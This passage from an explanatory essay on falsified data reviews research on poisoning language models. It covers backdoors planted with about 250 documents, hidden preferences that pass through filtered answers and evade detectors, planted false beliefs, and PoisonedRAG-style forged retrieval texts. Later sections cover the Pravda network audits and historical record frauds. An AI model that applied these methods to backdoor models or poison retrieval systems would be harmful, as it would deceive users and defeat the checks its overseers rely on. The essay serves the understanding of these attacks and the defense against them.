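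These figures also assume a falsifier who knows the clean training images, the type of model and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues note that success drops severely when falsifiers have to practise on a substitute model. But a 47% success rate on hard targets would still be alarming in a safety system, and a falsifier who can choose among many targets will pick an easy one. Access to the training data may not be the main obstacle. Han and colleagues cite a finding that somebody could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection, enough for some attacks, by buying expired web domains that its index still listed.

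### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary tests usually miss backdoors because they don't contain the trigger. Until recently, researchers assumed that a falsifier had to control a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, to plant one. On that assumption, the largest models would be the safest, because they train on more text and the falsifier would need more false documents.

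*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contradicts this assumption. In this joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, following a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The others, all from the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 false documents at random through the training text.

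Souly and colleagues tried to train the model to continue with gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

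The pattern also held for other behaviours. The researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many false examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. In these tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

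This result doesn't show that an attack on a commercial model would work. Companies train their models further after the initial training to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive this. In their language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and they describe earlier findings on whether backdoors survive as inconclusive. They also didn't plant complex behaviours, such as harmful actions by a model that operates other software, and don't know whether these would take more documents. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. They left data filtering to later work, and random gibberish is probably among the easier things to filter out.

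### Preferences hidden in bland answers

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning a model on pairs of requests and good answers. A "teacher" model, instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, gave short answers to requests from a public set of 52,000. The researchers then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target or show any liking for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, one describes an API, an interface between programs, as "A software intermediary."

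Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The test consisted of 50 variants of a request to name a favourite thing of some kind, such as a favourite president. In one set of trials with 20,000 examples, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 74% and Gemma-4-12B 6%. For Catholicism, the figures were 12%, 40% and 38%. The same models named neither target after training on clean answers. In earlier experiments, such preferences had passed only between closely related models, but this method worked from a Google model to an OpenAI one.

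None of 11 filters reliably stopped the attack. One was a control that deleted a random tenth of the data, and others looked for unusual word frequencies or odd clusters. Another was a language model that judged the examples after the researchers had told it the target, the method and the name of the teacher model, and shown it samples.

Paraphrasing every answer with a second model also failed. In the dataset that favoured the United Kingdom, the second model changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags", but models trained on the rewritten data still favoured the country. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on samples of known origin to tell clean answers from those written for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five classes. Each answer therefore contains very little evidence of the falsification.

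Audits of the finished models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, but they worked less well when the researchers made the preference appear only after a password.

### Why one attack needs a number and the other a share

In the main experiments with hidden preferences, every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. Two sets that were 40% poisoned worked equally well, one with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples and the other with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. For the backdoors, by contrast, 250 poisoned documents worked regardless of how much clean text surrounded them.

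The stage of training can't explain this difference, since Souly and colleagues found the fixed-number pattern in fine-tuning as well. The clean data are a more likely explanation, though neither study tests this directly. A made-up trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so clean documents contain nothing to contradict the planted response. A preference without a trigger, however, has to appear in ordinary answers, and every clean answer to a request for a story or an opinion trains the model to respond without it.

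A large dataset therefore protects against the two attacks to very different degrees. As the collection grows, the 250 documents become a smaller share of it, which makes them harder to find but no less effective. If instilling a preference takes something like 40% of the examples, a falsifier would have to supply 400,000 of one million. An outsider is unlikely to manage that, but a contractor who produces the whole instruction-tuning set could.

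Spreading out the false data helps the falsifier in both cases, for different reasons. A hidden preference gets past the filters because it is divided among thousands of answers, none of which looks wrong. The backdoor documents are individually conspicuous, but they are few and scattered. Models train on batches of examples and adjust their parameters once per batch. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more false examples when many were packed into the same batch, perhaps because the model then made fewer adjustments based on them. Tight clusters did get past the filters of 2018, but those examples were close together in content, not in the order of training.

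The effect also depends on how open-ended the requests are. In tests, Gemma-3 named the target more than half the time after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones. A request with only one right answer, such as converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves little room for the answer to show a preference.

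### False medical text

Poisoned training text could cause a decision-support system to give harmful medical advice. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a widely used training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to give harmful medical answers than models trained on the original text, but scored as well on the standard benchmarks for medical language models.

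Such benchmarks sample questions from the whole of medicine, so a model that has learned falsehoods about a few treatments loses few marks or none. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a different kind of tampering that would also be hard to detect this way. Directly altering 1.1% of a model's parameters planted false biomedical facts, while the model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks. No filter on training data could have detected this, because the training data were untouched.

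Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. Their program extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags the answer if it finds no matching relations in the graph. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and the reported accuracy implies that about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. The check works because the graph's contents don't come from the poisoned text, but it can't distinguish a false claim from a true finding that the curators haven't yet added.

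### Many documents that agree on a falsehood

The backdoors and hidden preferences changed how models behaved. A falsifier may instead want a model to accept a particular false statement, in which case the consistency of the false documents matters directly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model because controlling what a model takes to be true could be useful for AI safety. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model then produced news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents set in that world. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

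One of the 24 planted facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model for the temperature, and also had it write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, all of which depend on how hot the ovens run. The answers to such indirect questions usually fitted the planted facts, except for the most blatant falsehoods. A comparison with simpler training texts, which only reworded the description, showed that the variety of the documents was a main reason.

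The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In other tests, they used a second model to argue against the planted fact over four turns and point out contradictions. The first model's responses often supported the falsehood with details from the invented world. Extra time for reasoning made little difference. In one case, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B described 350°F as common advice in its reasoning, but its final answer was 450°F.

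How firmly a falsehood took hold depended on how plausible it was beforehand. Slocum and colleagues also trained detectors to distinguish planted falsehoods from true statements using activity patterns inside a smaller model.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Survived challenges? | Could the detectors identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | usually | no |
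| A conceivable event within the period covered | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | usually | in two cases out of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | usually | yes |
| A blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | less often | yes |

The result for recent events needs some caution, because the model often favored the false version even before the training. The researchers had picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the false claim that nothing had happened seemed more likely. A detector's success also doesn't prove that the model represents a statement as false. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the detectors may have picked up traces of that difference.

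Mackenzie's exception covered false data that were wrong in a way outside the Machine's experience. A false report of an event after the end of the training data fits this description, since nothing in those data contradicts it. The inverse-cube law of gravity, however, conflicts with the model's other training texts about planets, tides and satellites, none of which the falsifier controls. The model still used the false law to solve physics problems, and identified it as false only when the researchers asked it to find errors in a passage that stated it.

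Putting a falsehood in the prompt had a shallower effect. Slocum and colleagues tried 20 persuasive prompts per fact and kept the best. The model applied the falsehood in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes combining the two methods by training models on synthetic documents to accept whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned these facts more readily under repeated objections than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact did.

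## False documents that a language model consults

Many systems built on language models look up documents before they answer, so a falsifier can mislead them without touching their training data. The false document only has to be among the few passages the model reads for a given question. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned a falsehood placed in the prompt when someone challenged it, but a user who accepts the first answer won't challenge it.

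### From question to answer

The usual name for this arrangement is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, describe its three parts: a collection of texts, a retriever that searches the collection, and a language model that writes the answer. The collection may contain Wikipedia, news articles or a company's private files. The retriever turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A question then goes through five steps:

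1. The retriever turns the question into an embedding too.
2. It calculates how similar the question's embedding is to that of each text.
3. It keeps the k texts with the highest scores, where k is a small number such as five.
4. The system gives the language model these texts, the question and an instruction to answer.
5. The model writes an answer with the texts as its context.

One common measure of similarity multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers instead of hundreds, and the question "Is the east runway open today?" became (0.6, 0.8). A genuine notice that the runway is closed becomes (0.8, 0.6) and scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A page about the airport's restaurants becomes (1, 0) and scores 0.6. A forged notice that repeats the question and then announces that the runway has reopened might become (0.7, 0.71),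 which scores 0.99, higher than the genuine notice.

This score depends only on the wording of the question and the text, so it is the same whether the airport or a stranger wrote the notice. Web search engines also consider a site's reputation, which gives some protection, but a simple retriever for a private collection may have no similar check.

Ranking by similarity also tends to select passages that agree with one another. Copies of one article have almost the same embedding, so if one copy ranks near the top, the others do too, and all five passages that reach the model may come from the same author. Their agreement may then add nothing to the evidence, as with the copied reports of a closed bridge, but the model usually has no record of which passages are copies.

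If forged notices take all five places, the genuine notice ranks sixth and the model never receives it. Mackenzie expected a false datum to clash with "all other known data". In a retrieval system, the known data for a given question are only what the model has learned and the five retrieved passages, which can exclude a document in the same collection that would expose the forgery.

### Five texts among 2.7 million

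Zou and colleagues measured how few texts a falsifier needs to plant. The falsifier first chooses a question and a false answer, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook." Each planted text must rank among the top k texts retrieved for that question and make the model give the false answer.

These aims can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The researchers therefore first wrote a passage designed so that a model reading it alone would give the false answer, then added an opening that made the whole text resemble the question. The forged runway notice is built the same way.

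In the harder of two settings, the attacker couldn't read the collection, query the language model or examine the retriever. When the attacker planted five texts for each chosen question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, the system gave the false answer to 97% of those questions. Five other attack methods each succeeded on fewer than 70%.

The five false texts for any one question made up about one in every 536,000 texts in the collection. An auditor who read 10,000 documents picked at random would have had roughly a 2% chance of seeing one of them. The collection's size doesn't weaken the attack, because the retriever passes only the few top-ranked texts to the model. The false texts have to outnumber the genuine ones only among those few.

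An attacker still has to get the planted texts into the collection. Zou and colleagues suggest editing Wikipedia, setting up fake news sites for systems that search the web, or using an insider to add texts to a company's own files. They cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

The falsifier also has to predict the question, which is hard with members of the public but easy with a planning system that looks up the same things every morning. The 97% comes from tests on short-answer factual questions, and the models tested, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are several generations old. It shows what was possible in 2024 but doesn't establish the failure rate of a current system.

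### Later attacks and defences

A falsifier can succeed with fewer than five texts per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the falsifier to one and reports better results than existing attacks on several datasets. A single text can't outnumber the genuine passages retrieved with it, so its content has to lead the model to disregard them. For instance, a forged notice could say that notices of the runway's closure are still circulating but are out of date, which would make the genuine notices seem consistent with it.

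Zou and colleagues tried some defences against their own attack. One rewords the question before the search, so that a text written to match the original wording may rank lower. Another looks for texts with high perplexity, which catches strings of odd characters. Neither was sufficient, because the planted texts were meaningful prose about the subject of the question and still resembled a reworded version of it. They also contained none of the suspicious instructions to the model that earlier researchers had found easy to detect in a different kind of attack.

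*RevPRAG* (2024) proposes looking for signs of the attack in the model's internal activity as it answers. This gives the operator evidence that the documents don't contain, but it is evidence about the model's processing, not about the runway.

A system could also have the model answer from each passage separately and then take the majority answer. With five passages, this still gives the right answer if two are false, just as the operator of five thermometers could cope with two false readings. Against five planted texts, the system would have to retrieve more passages, which helps only if the collection contains enough genuine ones on the question. Twenty genuine passages would outnumber the planted texts, but two would not, however many passages the system retrieved.

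### Which passages a model believes

When a retrieved passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model has to favour one of them. Xie and colleagues tested this in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) by recording what a model answered from memory and then giving it a text that supported a different answer. Models often kept their original answer when the researchers had only swapped one name for another in the text, so the rest of the passage fitted the new name badly. They were much more likely to accept the false answer when another model had written a coherent text from scratch to support it.

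When the models received evidence for both answers, however, they tended to keep the answer they had learned in training, although they also tended to favour the answer with more passages supporting it. A falsifier is therefore most likely to succeed when the model receives only false evidence or learned nothing about the matter in training. For example, a model's training data contains nothing that can confirm or contradict a runway notice issued this morning.

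In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein gave language models real web pages with opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people treat as signs of quality, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. This helps a falsifier, who already has to make a text relevant so that the retriever will find it.

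References and a neutral tone are poor protection, since a forger can imitate both. A publisher's record is harder to fake, but a later audit of commercial chatbots suggests that they don't always make good use of that either. The audit found 34 answers that cited websites known for Russian propaganda. Four of them used the sites to support a false claim, and about a third of the rest presented the sites as one side in a set of "conflicting reports".

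### The Pravda network

The websites in that audit belong to the Pravda network, which shares only its name with the Soviet newspaper. The network is the best-documented case of someone apparently trying to influence language models by publishing a large volume of articles. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put its output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

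The network publishes almost nothing original. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it consists of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* counts 182 domains and subdomains that target at least 74 countries and regions, and attributes them to one centralised operation.

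The sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, so the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suspected that they were meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming" (for large language model). In a passage quoted by infoDOCKET (2025), it argued that the larger a set of pro-Russian narratives is, the more likely it is to end up in a model. NewsGuard also points to John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that he wanted to influence AI, but it doesn't show that the effort worked.

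According to NewsGuard's text in the AI Incident Database, it tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

A smaller audit came to a very different result. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported a false claim. The 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were 8% of the total, and the kind of prompt made a large difference:

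| Kind of prompt | Number of prompts | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

The article attributes this pattern to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for a well-known claim finds plenty of reputable coverage, but one that searches for an obscure claim about a biological laboratory in Armenia may find only the Pravda story.

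### Why the audits disagree

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules, so outsiders can't recalculate the 33% on a stricter definition.

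The choice of claims can't explain the whole difference, because the later audit reused five of NewsGuard's prompts. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those five prompts, they would make up 13% of the 160 answers, far short of 33%. The rest must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the wording of the remaining prompts or the choice of chatbots. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the later audit left out, including Claude, Meta AI and Perplexity. The chatbots may also have changed between the audits, since companies change them often and the later audit took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results.

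The 5% figure is less certain than 416 independent answers would make it. The answers come from only 52 combinations of chatbot and prompt, and three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same response each time a prompt was repeated. Gemini varied more and did worst, supporting false claims in 13.5% of its answers. With only 13 prompts, replacing two or three could have changed the overall rate noticeably. The researchers call their study preliminary.

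Neither figure measures the network's own effect. A chatbot can repeat a Kremlin claim that it found in Russian state media, or learned in training, without having read any Pravda site. Isolating the network's effect would require comparing the chatbots' answers with those they would have given if the network didn't exist. The citations are better evidence because they show that a chatbot's search reached the sites, but only 1% of all answers cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

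The case for data voids is fairly strong, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation than the article suggests. The researchers reason that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts, and they found citations only for obscure ones. But a falsifier who understood retrieval would target obscure topics and produce the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially.

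A falsifier can mislead a language model by inventing an event. Honest reporters don't write about the event until the story has spread far enough to need debunking, so the first documents about it all come from the falsifier. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes something similar in Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation campaign. The campaign's stories pass through so many fringe outlets that they eventually appear in ordinary search results, where chatbots find the same terms repeated across the web.

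Flooding the web with false articles seems to have little effect on subjects that many others have covered, at least in the answers of the chatbots tested in 2025. It works better on subjects that few other sources cover, and there it may not take millions of articles, since five or fewer texts were enough in the experiments with planted texts.

### Open sources in military analysis

A chatbot's user can often check an answer against a newspaper, but newspapers seldom cover the subjects that military analysts work on. Some of the analysts' systems also combine secret material with documents that anyone could have written.

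In 2024, thousands of analysts in the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-developed system that summarises documents and answers questions about them. Fortune (2024) reported that it ran on unclassified data that were publicly or commercially available. Militaries fairly recently began combining such data with their own. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, and that satellites and intercepted messages cover only part of what commanders want to know. It also warns that each added source gives an adversary another point of attack. For example, a forger who cannot alter a satellite's readings can still publish false information on a web page.

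Researchers writing about this danger have mostly tried to anticipate it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office published on 29 September, examines how attacks on military AI could affect escalation, trust and the ability to identify the attacker. It argues that earlier work focused on AI systems that function properly and paid little attention to what happens when someone disrupts them. It also argues that interference will have greater consequences as militaries rely more on these systems, which is plausible but still a forecast.

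Kunertova's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) draws on interviews, a closed expert workshop and invented scenarios. She lists poisoned training data and deceived sensors among the likely forms of attack, and warns that an adversary could flood a decision-support system with meaningless data. She doesn't think these vulnerabilities are fundamentally new, and considers people the weakest part of the system. Her methods can show what informed people expect, but not how often such attacks would succeed.

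SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that a recommendation may bias commanders towards acting if they can't see the reasons for it, and that a faster system leaves them less time for doubts.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), an older study, gives grounds for scepticism. It found that many attacks designed to hide objects from the American military's AI systems were infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need to know too much about the system and had no practical way to deliver the attack. That conclusion doesn't carry over easily to planted documents, since Zou's falsifier knew almost nothing about the system under attack, and a public website is a practical way to deliver a text. But the published summaries of these studies contain no confirmed case of planted documents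 misleading a military system, so the studies' warnings rest mainly on laboratory results and expert judgement.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

A well-reported military near miss in 2026 had a different cause. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described a report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

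The fullest retelling is in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report.

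According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. Its conclusion was formatted like any other intelligence report, and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the error and its source. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

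The account depends on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report was "entirely false" and another that it "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN didn't say what the ship was really carrying and US Central Command didn't immediately respond to questions. CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

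Homeland Security Newswire uses the case to illustrate the risks of combining different sources of data. But in all these accounts, the chatbot drew a false conclusion from the material it had, so no check on that material would have prevented the error. None of them suggests that anyone had planted false data.

Kunertova warns that outsiders may find it hard to tell interference from an ordinary malfunction, and a commander reading this report could not have told from its text which one had produced it. Checking the intelligence behind the report settled the question, because that intelligence didn't support the claim. If someone had forged the manifest to list nuclear components, it would have agreed with the report, and the officials would have needed to ask who issued the manifest or what was in the hold.

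## Fabricated records and the traces they leave

An organisation that fabricates its own records can produce thousands of them, along with the files and ledgers that should accompany them. An American insurer and the officials of a Soviet republic did this for years, and a medical-data company may have done something similar in 2020. In each case, outsiders made major decisions based on the records.

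### Equity Funding's invented policies

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold a package of investment-fund shares and life insurance. Customers bought fund shares every year and borrowed against them to pay their insurance premiums. In 1972 its life-insurance subsidiary claimed to have $3 billion of insurance in force. About $2 billion of this was fake, according to *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973). The group had also invented about $110 million of assets, more than the roughly $75 million it claimed to have earned in its entire history.

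Other insurers bought many of the policies through coinsurance, in which a second company pays for a policy upfront and then receives most of the later premiums. Coinsurers such as Ranger National Life paid an unusually high price because Equity Funding guaranteed that most customers would renew. Four banks lent the group $50.5 million. Shareholders had paid as much as $80 a share, and according to Fortune (2025), investors lost $300 million.

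The fake policies created a need for cash that grew every year. A real policy with a premium of $1,000 brought in $1,000 from the customer and $800 from the coinsurer. A fake one brought in only the $800. In each later year, the company owed the coinsurer 90% of the renewal premium, or $900, although no customer had paid anything. It raised this money by selling more fake policies. If every policy appeared to renew, $1,000 of fake premiums in the first year would require another $1,125 in the second, about $2,400 in the third and $5,100 in the fourth. The company could keep its ledgers consistent with one another indefinitely, but it still had to pay the coinsurers real money.

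Auditors examined the business repeatedly. Haskins & Sells, the subsidiary's auditor, treated the premium income from the parent company as the best proof that the policyholders existed. But the parent was recording loans to invented customers and crediting the subsidiary with matching premiums, so the two companies' books agreed.

Another firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, checked the policies for Ranger's owner and came closer to the truth. In early 1971 it found problems, such as missing files, with more than 20% of the policies it sampled. Life-insurance auditors didn't normally write to policyholders, and Equity Funding's second-in-command, Fred Levin, forbade it, saying it would "upset the salesmen". The auditors wrote to the salesmen instead. Of about 66 letters, 49 came back confirming the policies. One participant in the fraud believed the branches had been told to confirm whatever the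 letters asked.

A third firm, Seidman & Seidman, audited the loans to customers. About 20,000 customers had a package, but the company wanted to report 50,000, so it repeated account numbers until the list was long enough. The numbers had five digits, but the printout for the auditors showed only the last three. With only 1,000 possible three-digit endings, even a genuine list of 20,000 accounts would repeat each ending about 20 times.

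The full numbers would have exposed the trick. If half the accounts appeared twice and half three times, a random sample of 2,000 entries would contain about 60 matching pairs, while a sample from a genuine list would contain none. The auditors chose 2,000 accounts to confirm directly with customers, but someone involved in the fraud obtained the sample, used a computer to find the duplicates and substituted other names and addresses. Some belonged to friends who could be persuaded to return a confirmation.

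Equity Funding's published documents claimed that it sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, mostly policies of the Pennsylvania Life Insurance Company. Pennsylvania Life's published documents put Equity Funding's sales of its policies at $58.6 million. Statisticians make the same kind of mirror check on exports and imports, but apparently no auditor or regulator compared these two figures. The financial weekly *Barron's* reported the discrepancy in April 1973, after Equity Funding had collapsed.

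The fraud came to light because the company fired Ronald Secrist, an executive who knew about it. On 7 March 1973, he told New York's insurance regulator and Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst. The SEC (1973), the US stock market regulator, records that two days later a Californian official told its staff about a former employee's report.

Investigators then checked the company's records with outside sources. Examiners visited the Chicago bank that supposedly held $24.6 million of the subsidiary's bonds and learned that the bonds had never been there. The auditors finally telephoned policyholders. Of the 35 they reached, only six confirmed the policies in the company's records.

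Warning signs had appeared inside the company too. Its computer assigned the fake policies to "Department 99", and some data-processing staff had wondered why nobody ever billed those customers.

### Cotton that did not exist

In Soviet Uzbekistan, officials who should have stopped the falsifiers helped them. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from the republic. According to Cucciolla's *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (2017), the political survival of the republic's leaders came to depend on reaching the target by any means. Officials who reported success received medals and promotions.

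Cucciolla (2017) writes in *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* that the Soviet state paid for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of nonexistent cotton every year. Between 1976 and 1983, the fraud cost the state almost 4 billion rubles.

Loshak (1988), in *Up Against the “Mafia”*, gives a much higher figure for one year. Sharaf Rashidov, who had led the republic since 1959, died in 1983. His successor promised to deliver the six million tons, then told the head of the republic's government to add 240,000 tons to the harvest already reported. Loshak puts that year's total additions at nearly a million tons. The lower figure may refer to cleaned fibre, which makes up about a third of the weight of raw cotton, so the two estimates may roughly agree.

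Falsified harvest reports misled central planners. The state paid for cotton that its mills would never receive, and each falsely reported success made an unrealistic target look achievable.

A plausibility check might not have detected the false figures. Adding 300,000 tons to a harvest of six million raises it by 5%, which would pass the European statisticians' rule allowing a 10% change from the previous period. Even an addition of a million tons could pass if officials built up to it over several years.

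Few of the people who read the reports on the way to Moscow were honest, either. According to Loshak, the party chief of the Bukhara region gave 10,000 rubles to a deputy interior minister of the Soviet Union, who promised not to report the region's shortcomings. Ordinary people knew what was going on but kept silent. In one village, investigators found that the collective farm hadn't paid wages for six months and that nobody had complained.

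The investigation began with bribery in Bukhara, not with the harvest figures. Moscow sent Telman Gdlian there to investigate in the spring of 1983, a few months after the death of Leonid Brezhnev, whose government had tolerated such practices. His inquiry gradually reached the republic's leaders. In 1988, a prosecutor announced the arrests of the former party leader and former president, as the Los Angeles Times' *New Uzbek Anti-Corruption Arrests Told* reported. The purges and trials officially involved more than 20,000 people.

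Some of the evidence from these cases is doubtful. Loshak's article is an admiring profile of Gdlian, but in 1989 a senior Soviet prosecutor accused Gdlian and his deputy of extorting confessions, including by torture. Uzbekistan's leaders had political reasons to repeat the accusation, since they were starting to present the affair as Soviet persecution of their nation. Cucciolla describes how they used the accusation, but still treats the cotton fraud as real. The details that rest on confessions, including who ordered what, deserve more caution than the existence of the fraud.

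### Surgisphere's hospital database

On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study reporting that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine harmed patients with COVID-19. The study claimed to cover 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. According to *The Scientist*, the World Health Organization (WHO) and several other bodies responded by suspending trials of the drug.

The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder was one of the four authors. The American College of Cardiology's *Retraction of Two Published Studies Related to COVID-19 From Lancet, NEJM* (2020) reports that the company's database had also supplied records from 169 hospitals on three continents for a study of heart drugs in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

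In a statement quoted by Live Science, Surgisphere said it drew its data directly from its hospital customers' electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals would normally count as hundreds of sources, but only Surgisphere had access to the combined database. Both studies passed peer review, but reviewers mostly work from a paper's text and tables and don't usually ask hospitals whether they supplied the records.

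Readers soon found problems. For example, the *Lancet* paper reported 73 deaths in Australian hospitals by 21 April, when public counts showed only 67 in the whole country. *The Guardian* then investigated the company and found, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's summary, that some employees had little or no scientific background and that a supposedly leading hospital database had no online presence.

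The *Lancet* paper's other three authors asked independent reviewers to find out where the data came from and to repeat the analysis. According to TCTMD's *COVID-19 Upset*, Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, its hospital contracts or its audit report, saying that this would breach confidentiality. The three authors withdrew the paper about two weeks after publication. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) cite concerns about the truth of both the data and the analyses in their notice, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*. The other journal's paper was also withdrawn. The WHO had already announced on 3 June that its trial would resume.

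The refusal left open whether Surgisphere invented patients or held some genuine records and misrepresented them. Statistical tests can help distinguish invented records from genuine ones, but only if somebody can examine the records.

### Results that fit too well

In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher re-examined the experiments with which Gregor Mendel had founded genetics in the 1860s. Mendel's theory predicts, for example, that certain crosses of pea plants will produce three-quarters round seeds and one-quarter wrinkled seeds on average. Actual counts vary by chance. Out of 8,000 seeds, an average of 6,000 should be round, with a standard deviation of about 39. A count within one seed of 6,000 would occur in only about 3% of such experiments. One such result could be luck, but a long series of them would be suspicious.

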